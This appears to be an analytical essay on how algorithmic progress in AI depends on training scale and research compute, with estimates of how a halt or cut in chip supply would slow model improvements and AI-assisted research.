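Researchers usually describe an improvement with a single number, such as a gain of 2 for a method that halves the compute needed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replaced the number with a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some result with compute C, the new method reaches it with:

C / f(C)

When f(C) is 2 for every C, the method halves the compute needed for both small experiments and the largest training runs. The gain is scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C. Suppose f(C) is 2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 6 for a run of 10²⁴. The method's inventors measure a twofold gain in small runs. Developers adopt it, and over the next few years their runs grow from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain over the old method triples, although nobody has invented anything new.

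In a freeze, these developers would keep the sixfold gain, but it would stop rising. In a cut, they would lose some of it because they would have to go back to smaller runs. So in the formula E = A × C, A depends partly on C, and A would grow more slowly in a freeze even if researchers worked as hard as before.

### Small changes in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues first looked at ordinary improvements to the transformer. They took a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components one at a time with alternatives, mostly older ones. They then measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss, the error in predicting text.

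Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest of these reductions, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. A newer method of adjusting the parameters during training gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

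The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but a transformer with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's importance. Amodei describes companies regularly finding gains of 1.2 or 2 times, but a company that multiplies such gains together may overstate its progress.

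Moving from the designs that preceded the transformer to a modern one gave a total gain of 7.9 times at this small scale. Allowing for changes they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements together come to less than 100 times for small runs. The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to published models implied a gain of 22,000 times.

### The transformer's growing lead

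The transformer explains much of that difference. Before 2017, most language models used the long short-term memory (LSTM) design, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs.

No model can predict text perfectly, so they first subtracted the loss that they estimated even a perfect model would have, about 1.9 on their scale. The excess loss then fell along a simple curve:

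excess loss = a × C^(−b)

The exponent b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's lead therefore grows about 18-fold each time the excess loss halves. At an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much.

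The transformer without its post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. So those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale, while the switch from the LSTM helps more as scale increases.

Other evidence supports a large gain from the transformer in 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, uses translation results from the original transformer paper. The best earlier model for one task took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times less. A larger transformer matched a group of earlier models that used about 50 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels.

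### Correcting a recipe

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe that put most of any extra compute into the size of the model. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following it would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which means 10 times each in this example. Their recipe is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it.

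Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its experiments were small. Its recipe and Hoffmann's nearly agree at the scale it tested but diverge at larger scales, so correcting the mistake saves more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's equation to calculate the gain, without training any models. The gain was about 3.7 times at 2023 compute levels, and it grows roughly with the square root of compute in very large runs.

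The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe until Hoffmann's team corrected it, and it is unclear how many did. This kind of gain also can't be repeated, because a developer that already uses the right recipe gets nothing more from the correction, however much its runs grow.

### How much two changes explain

In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues combined all these estimates into a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM by 2023. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes supply 10.3 of the total's roughly 11.7 doublings, or 88%.

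The total has changed a lot between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,930 times by 2023, and the first version gave 21,400 times by 2025. The share for the two scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90%, so it is the more dependable result.

Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest models tested took around 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and the estimate for 2023 is for runs about 100,000 times larger. To check how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

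The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, but it would take a lot of tuning to close one that grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments.

A deeper problem is that nobody has wanted to train a large LSTM for years. The first version of the paper gives an example in which developers keep training the same kind of transformer with increasing compute. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a slightly older transformer. The second measure is the relevant one in a bust, because the comparison with the LSTM can show rapid progress in years when developers have learned nothing new.

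Anson Ho also wrote in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured progress might come from scaling up a few such changes rather than discovering many new ones.

### Progress at a fixed scale

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the first version of the MIT paper to calculate how fast algorithms improve without growing compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

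A freeze would probably cut the speed of algorithmic progress by more than half, because the 13-month doubling time is too generous as a forecast. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the single step to the transformer, which is estimated at about 60 to 90 times at the compute levels of the time. Everything else in those eight years added roughly a factor of two or three, or a doubling every six to ten years. On this evidence alone, a freeze would stop most algorithmic progress unless researchers found another change as important as the transformer.

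Forethought is less certain about the future than these numbers suggest. It imagines that each scale of compute opens up a new pool of possible methods, which researchers explore as more of them get enough chips to work at that scale. The pools could differ greatly in size, so past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to how much is left to find at 10²⁷.

If this idea is right, a bust would affect algorithmic progress in two opposite ways. Developers reached today's scale only recently, so many useful methods for it may still be undiscovered, and researchers could keep finding them for years after compute stopped growing. But a freeze in compute would also make it harder to notice a new method as important as the transformer. According to Forethought, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today, because its advantage is so large at the current scale. At a small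 enough scale, though, some researchers found the LSTM more efficient. If a new method outperforms existing ones only in runs ten times larger than anyone can afford, few people will have a reason to pursue it.

### Better data and post-training

The MIT experiments hold the training text constant and stop before post-training, so they leave out two of the main ways developers have improved models since 2023. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* fills part of this gap. It compares models and datasets from 2019 to 2025 using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and measures results on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. This comes close to a direct test of progress at fixed compute.

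At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth 12 times as much compute, and six years of better model designs were worth 3.7 times as much. The two gains overlapped a good deal, so together they were worth about 15 times as much compute. That is 1.57 times a year, or a doubling about every 18 months, which is much slower than the threefold yearly gain Ho and colleagues estimated but far faster than the MIT figures imply without the transformer.

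It is less clear whether the gains from data would last. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same large collection of web pages, and researchers can improve a selection only so much before they run out of good pages. Selection may also matter less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps small runs but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. A bust would push developers towards smaller runs, where careful selection helps more.

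Small runs like these also understate the benefits of work on model design, much of which has gone into keeping very large runs stable and within the chips' memory. If computing stopped growing, developers would keep these improvements but have less use for new ones of the same kind.

Post-training is harder to judge. Teaching models to reason through trial and error has brought large gains, and the first version of the MIT paper cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Nobody has measured how this gain changes with scale. Forethought thinks it probably grows, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before it can learn from its successes, and small models rarely do. Studies have also found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But Forethought says it has no conclusive evidence.

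### Gains that work in small models

Sanderson and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They sorted methods into those that should help at any scale and those that should help mainly in large models, then measured how many training steps each method needed to match the loss of a plain model trained for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

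| Method | Expected to help | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | At any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | At any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | At any scale | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | At any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | In large models | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | In large models | 0.52 | 0.96 |

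The two methods for large models reduce the computation attention needs by storing less information about each token or by letting it look back at only some of the earlier ones. They made the smaller model much worse and caused only a slight net loss in the larger one, because small models lose quality this way and gain little in return.

These two results may be too low. On the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the plain model, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. If so, the methods improved more with scale than the table shows.

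Sanderson and colleagues concluded from the 3.48-fold gain that models would keep improving if compute froze tomorrow, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The combined gain fell to 1.80-fold in a model only about twice as large. The runs were also only about a twelfth of the length needed to train GPT-2 fully, so the gains may partly reflect faster learning early in training. All three methods were old ones that developers already use. They show that such methods exist, but continued improvement during a freeze would require new ones.

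Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, drew a more pessimistic lesson from it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he estimates that methods that need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. This is a rough judgement, but it agrees with the MIT result that a few such methods dominate.

Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress. Davidson thinks researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow as frontier-sized runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, which is far more compute than most researchers ever had and probably enough to show which methods will work at scale. If Josephson is right, the leading laboratories could still find some scale-dependent methods during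 a freeze, because they would keep those chips.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts, DeepSeek's largest source of savings, may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a fixed twofold gain, based on earlier studies, and didn't test it. Sanderson and colleagues didn't test it either, but judged from published results that most of the benefit appears in very large models, those trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. A small model benefits less from dividing its knowledge among many experts, and the routing takes some computation at any size.

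Forethought reports two later estimates of the gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* puts it at 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* puts it at 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates conflict on size, since the second is larger at a smaller scale, but in both studies the gain keeps rising with compute.

If this is right, V3 benefited from the size of its training run as well as from clever engineering. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute would probably save a smaller proportion by copying the design. Counting the mixture of experts as scale-dependent would also raise the MIT paper's 88% share, because it was one of the largest gains the paper had classed as scale-independent.

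### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best evidence that methods can improve quickly on fixed hardware comes from the NanoGPT speedrun contest. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invites anyone to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. Contestants may change almost anything except the text. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI systems can do research, considers the contest useful because the task resembles real AI research and the records show how progress accumulated.

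| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| Mid-October 2024 | 12 minutes |
| January 2025 | 2 minutes 56 seconds |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

Contestants cut the time needed to reach the target by a factor of 35 in about two years, using the same hardware throughout. The first 15-fold cut took eight months. By then the winning program needed 0.73 billion tokens of text, down from 10 billion, so most of that improvement came from learning more from each token. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and also found that most of the time saved came from doing less arithmetic.

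This is hard to reconcile with the MIT result. By the usual rule of thumb, the starting program used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the fixed scale at which Forethought found little progress apart from the transformer. The contestants started with a transformer and still found a gain of well over tenfold.

The early gains came quickly partly because the speedrun started from a plain copy of GPT-2. The first record came from adjusting the learning rate and adding rotary position encoding, which other developers already used. Progress then slowed. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. From February 2025 to June 2026, the time halved about every 13 months. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds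 took the record to 81.2 seconds. About two weeks later, Wang (2026) reported that a group called Recursive had used AI to cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.3.

Contestants also tune their programs for one small model, one dataset and one target, and Jordan agrees that some of their methods probably won't work in larger models. In one test, he used the version from mid-October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times larger than the small one. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while the standard program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same version was about 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the starting program. Most of the gain therefore survived, though the two comparisons use different measures.

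Some of the speedrun's methods have already proved useful outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that he could now use many of them to match the 2019 GPT-2 for about $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, though part of the fall came from cheaper hardware.

The speedrun therefore suggests that algorithmic progress probably wouldn't stop completely during a freeze. But it measures catch-up progress, meaning the use of less computing to reach a capability that was already five years old when the contest started. It offers little evidence about whether eight chips, or eight hundred thousand, would support new capabilities at the frontier.

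### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In at least one case, frontier AI capabilities advanced with a smaller training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 scored clearly higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark results.

Epoch thought GPT-5 most likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model that OpenAI had improved mainly through pre-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI could start from a smaller model and devote a lot of compute to teaching it to reason, which at the time gave a bigger improvement than pre-training for the same compute. GPT-5 also uses more compute to answer hard questions, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

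This counts against the strongest form of the scale-dependent view, that the frontier stops advancing as soon as training runs stop growing. A developer in a freeze could still improve its best model by moving compute to whichever stage of training gives the largest return. This is weaker evidence about a lasting freeze, because OpenAI's total computing was growing at the time, and its researchers had plenty of chips for working out how to reallocate compute this way.

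The move also takes more compute each time a developer repeats it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training. Raising post-training tenfold adds 9 units, which is easily manageable even with a frozen budget. Raising it tenfold again adds another 90, so the developer would have to nearly double its total or give up most of its pre-training. By V3.2, DeepSeek had raised its post-training compute to more than a tenth of its pre-training compute, so it has used up much of the gain available from small increases.

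## How much computing does the search for better algorithms need?

The search for better algorithms takes most of the computing that leading developers use for research and development, so a bust could slow the search. As a rough estimate, a laboratory that kept its researchers but lost four-fifths of its chips would find improvements about half as fast. AI systems that help with research may change this, but they run on the same chips.

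Researchers need chips because they can rarely predict which ideas will work. To test a change, they train one small model with it and one without, then compare them. If the result looks good, they repeat the test at larger sizes, since some gains depend on scale. Many ideas fail, and testing those uses computing too.

### OpenAI's computing in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, when it rented its chips from cloud companies. Documents that OpenAI had shown investors listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it estimated that research in 2024 cost $2 billion. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, so Epoch added the two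 to get $5 billion.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. The other 90% went on trial runs, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

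The documents dated from September 2024 and relied on forecasts for the end of the year, and the two-year assumption is a guess. But a different guess would hardly change the result. Final runs would have accounted for 8% of the total if OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, and 12% if $1 billion was the whole cost for the year.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar figures when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, but its share falls to about 12% without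 its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

These figures measure spending rather than the number of operations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job, so final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the FLOP.

This split could let a developer protect its final training run in a bust. A developer with 100 units of compute for research and development, for example, might use 10 for its final run and 90 for everything else. If a bust halved its compute, it could keep the final run the same size by cutting everything else from 90 units to 40. Its next model would suffer little, because its researchers would already have found the methods for it. Later models would suffer more, since fewer experiments would have produced fewer new methods.

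### What 36 published methods cost to develop

Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much computing it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3 (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the computing power of the chips the researchers had used.

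The computing used to develop better algorithms has varied widely. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The experiments behind multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of compressing keys and values, took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 4,000 times as much.

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible amount of computing. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, such as splitting a model across many chips. Researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that such a method gives the same answer, but they need a lot of chips for a short time. One used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

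For the other 27 innovations, the FLOP used in development grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the power of the hardware grew 2.14-fold a year. The computing that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the growth. Barnett sums this up as a doubling each year among innovations that use significant resources.

He then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on computing. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100 GPUs, would still have allowed about half of them. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

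However, most of the methods that would still have been possible are fairly old. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than 50 times the median for all 36 on the list, and the GPT-2 cap would have ruled them out. Barnett expects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need negligible FLOP, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and that caps at that level might slow progress.

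### A cap on each project and a smaller budget

A bust would reduce the total researchers can spend on all their projects, whereas Barnett's caps limit the size of each project but not the number.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for experiments, uses 5 on each idea, and finds that one idea in ten works. It can test 20 ideas and will find about two good ones. A cap of 5 units per project would not reduce that number. If the laboratory has only 50 units, it can test ten ideas and will find about one good one, even though each test still takes 5 units. Barnett's calculation covers only the ideas that worked, so it leaves out this loss.

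Inventing better algorithms may take far less computing than a company like OpenAI uses outside its final training runs. All the experiments in Barnett's table add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 once took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. So a decade of published inventions from many laboratories used less than half as much computing as one fairly cheap training run, whereas OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on other work as on its final runs.

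The limitations Barnett lists explain much of the gap. The published experiments leave out failed attempts, the earlier work an invention built on, and most later large-scale tests. His totals also exclude post-training and whatever closed laboratories have kept secret. He calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed, because researchers short of chips could run smaller tests and stop the bad ones earlier.

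His catalogue suggests that a university group or a small company could keep inventing useful methods during a bust with the chips it already has. It provides much less evidence about how many ideas a leading laboratory would have to give up.

### Replacing chips with thought

A laboratory with fewer chips could still ask its researchers to choose experiments more carefully. How well this would work depends on how easily thought can replace computing, and economists describe such trade-offs with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Applied to research, it says:

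speed = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r)

K is experiment compute and L is researchers' labour. Both equal 1 today, so the speed of research is also 1. The number r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so extra drivers are useless without more lorries. When σ is above 1, a laboratory can do without most of one input if it has enough of the other. The formula gives compute and labour equal weight, which is a common assumption.

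Suppose a laboratory keeps all its researchers but loses four-fifths of its compute, so K is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, and the expression in brackets is ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. Raising that to the power −1 gives one-third of today's speed. The table gives results for other values of σ, and its last column shows the greatest speed that unlimited researchers could reach with today's compute.

| σ | Speed with a fifth of the compute | Greatest speed with unlimited researchers |
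|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 0.39 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 0.42 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 0.54 | No limit |

Most of the debate about σ concerns the last column, because people want to know whether millions of AI researchers could set off runaway progress without more chips. The answer depends on whether σ is 0.71 or 1. The value of σ matters much less for a bust, since the speed after the cut is between a third and a little over half of the earlier speed for every σ from 0.5 to 2.58.

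### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the laboratories divided their spending as computing became cheaper relative to staff. A laboratory should spend a larger share on chips if they can easily replace people, and a larger share on people if it needs both, so that staff don't become the bottleneck.

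The price of computing fell steeply compared with wages, and the laboratories spent a growing share on computing. In the first version of the model, this gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

The second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. If training runs grow tenfold, each such experiment also needs ten times as much compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which means no substitution at all.

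So the same spending pattern supports opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computing for. Whitfill and Wu lean slightly towards the second version, arguing that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. They are cautious because their data are limited. They have only 27 observations, had to guess many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fits badly with Epoch's finding that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research and development spending for final runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but one that changed over time could distort both estimates.

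The first estimate is also less secure than it looks, because calculating the price of computing another way lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line.

In the second version, the speed of the search depends on research compute divided by training compute. A developer that cut both by half in a bust could run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because its frontier models would be smaller too, and its search would not slow. That makes sense if the developer accepts smaller models and looks for ways to improve them. If it keeps training models at the old size, it has to take the whole cut out of its experiments, and in this version the search slows in proportion.

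### Davidson's doubts about a tight limit

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that computing probably limits research less than economists' estimates from other industries suggest. Those estimates put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, with one for American manufacturing at 0.7. If σ were 0.7, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make AI research only about six times faster. Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible because such researchers could redesign experiments, run smaller ones and speed up every part of the software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options.

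He also doubts that the estimates apply so far outside the conditions they were based on. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI researchers could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having cleverer ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whatever they have most of.

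Those arguments are about adding labour, but two others apply directly to a bust. The first is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can train twice as many such models on the same chips. The number of experiments could therefore keep growing even if the supply of chips did not, as long as researchers learn enough from models of the same ability as before.

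The search for better algorithms may be limited by a need for experiments close to the size of the latest models. Davidson makes the same objection that Josephson reported: such experiments have become rarer, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the limit, but it is less reassuring about gains that depend on scale, because training runs kept growing throughout that period.

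He also argues that there are several routes to better AI, including better data and software built around a finished model, and that some need few large experiments, so researchers would turn to whichever route was least limited by computing. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1 but warns that he could change his mind.

### A rule of thumb for a cut

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if compute fell to a fifth while the number and quality of researchers stayed the same, algorithmic progress would go about half as fast. He assumes that the speed of research is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.5, so this cut would slow research by a factor of about 2.2. A survey connected with *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, implies an exponent of 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.0. Under Greenblatt's assumption, which corresponds to the row of the table where σ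 is 1, halving compute would leave research at about 70% of its old speed.

The exponent is a judgement, but it can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the exponent for each input should equal that input's share of spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes on researchers' salaries. If computing accounts for the rest, its exponent is about 0.67, and a fivefold cut in computing makes research 2.9 times slower.

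Companies may not divide their budgets so neatly. They also buy chips to serve customers or prepare for future research, and they get some through partnerships instead of buying them. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its output 1.5 times, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18 times, even though it spends more on chips. That guess implies an exponent of only 0.24, so a fivefold cut in chips would make research about 1.5 times slower. Greenblatt's figure is between the two estimates, which is a reason to use it but doesn't prove it correct.

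His rule applies to a sudden cut in computing while the researchers stay the same. A freeze instead removes growth that the search may have depended on. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, meaning people and computing together, has roughly tripled each year, as has the efficiency of algorithms. If each improvement makes the next harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to keep the rate of improvement steady.

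In the simplest equation that fits those numbers, constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency each year instead of multiplying it. Starting from 1, efficiency would reach about 2.1 after one year of frozen effort, compared with 3 if effort had kept growing. After three years it would reach 4.3, compared with 27. A laboratory that stopped adding chips could still hire people, and other equations that fit the same history give a gentler slowdown. But all these equations imply that a long freeze would do more damage than its first year suggests.

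### AI systems that do research

AI systems could ease the limit that scarce chips place on the search for better algorithms if they did more of the thinking, which becomes more valuable when chips are short. In 2026 the laboratories published several measures of how much they were using such systems. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool, and output per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

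Code is only one part of research, and more of it doesn't necessarily mean better methods. A more relevant measure is how well AI systems choose what to try. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them.

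In an outside test reported by The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version of the NanoGPT speedrun program, and they made only small contributions. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The comparison slightly favours people, because the human average includes early gains that were much easier to find. Recursive's later record, set with AI's help, also counts in the models' favour.

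*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI systems that help with research to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and has so far picked the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, these systems would give researchers a burst of easy improvements, and the gains would then shrink until the systems could find harder ones.

If AI made researchers four times as productive and a bust cut compute to a fifth, research would run at about 0.9 of its original speed with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, it would run at about 0.4, because researchers would have more ideas than they had chips to test. So σ becomes important again once AI supplies much more labour. Even with σ at 1, research would be slower than it would have been without the bust, when the same AI assistance would have doubled its speed.

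The most ambitious hope is that AI systems would improve AI fast enough for progress to accelerate without adding people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close this is. They calculated that each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 on that index.

One estimate of the actual figure uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Crediting that gap with the whole fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported gives a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, progress would not sustain itself, even on a generous reading of the evidence. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, so the average may understate the current effect.

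The threshold also depends on a model in which better methods help equally at every scale. In a METR (2026) note, two of the researchers who calculated it call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In their view, the evidence that a shortage of experiments would stop it is not overwhelming. Other recent work does not address the question, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which leaves experiment compute out of its model.

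### The chips that AI researchers use

The coding agents that help researchers also need computing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

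This is still a small part of the total. At $600 a day for 250 working days, a thousand researchers would use $150 million a year, or 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory could easily keep paying for that in a bust, and the assistants may free some chips. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol made several improvements to the efficiency of its own systems without supervision, though these were for running models for users, not training them.

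If AI systems did most of the research, a cut in chips would reduce the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. Greenblatt expects that a fivefold cut would slow a fully automated laboratory about 3.5 times, compared with about twice for one staffed by people. He gives less weight to losing parallel AI researchers than to losing experiments, because ten researchers working side by side achieve less than one who thinks ten times as fast. Automation could make research much faster overall and still leave it more exposed to a shortage of chips.

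## How much computing hardware would a bust leave in use?

A bust would probably leave most of the world's AI chips running for at least two years, even if nobody bought another one. Owners would have little reason to switch off chips they have already paid for, and most of those chips are young because sales have grown so fast.

### The installed stock

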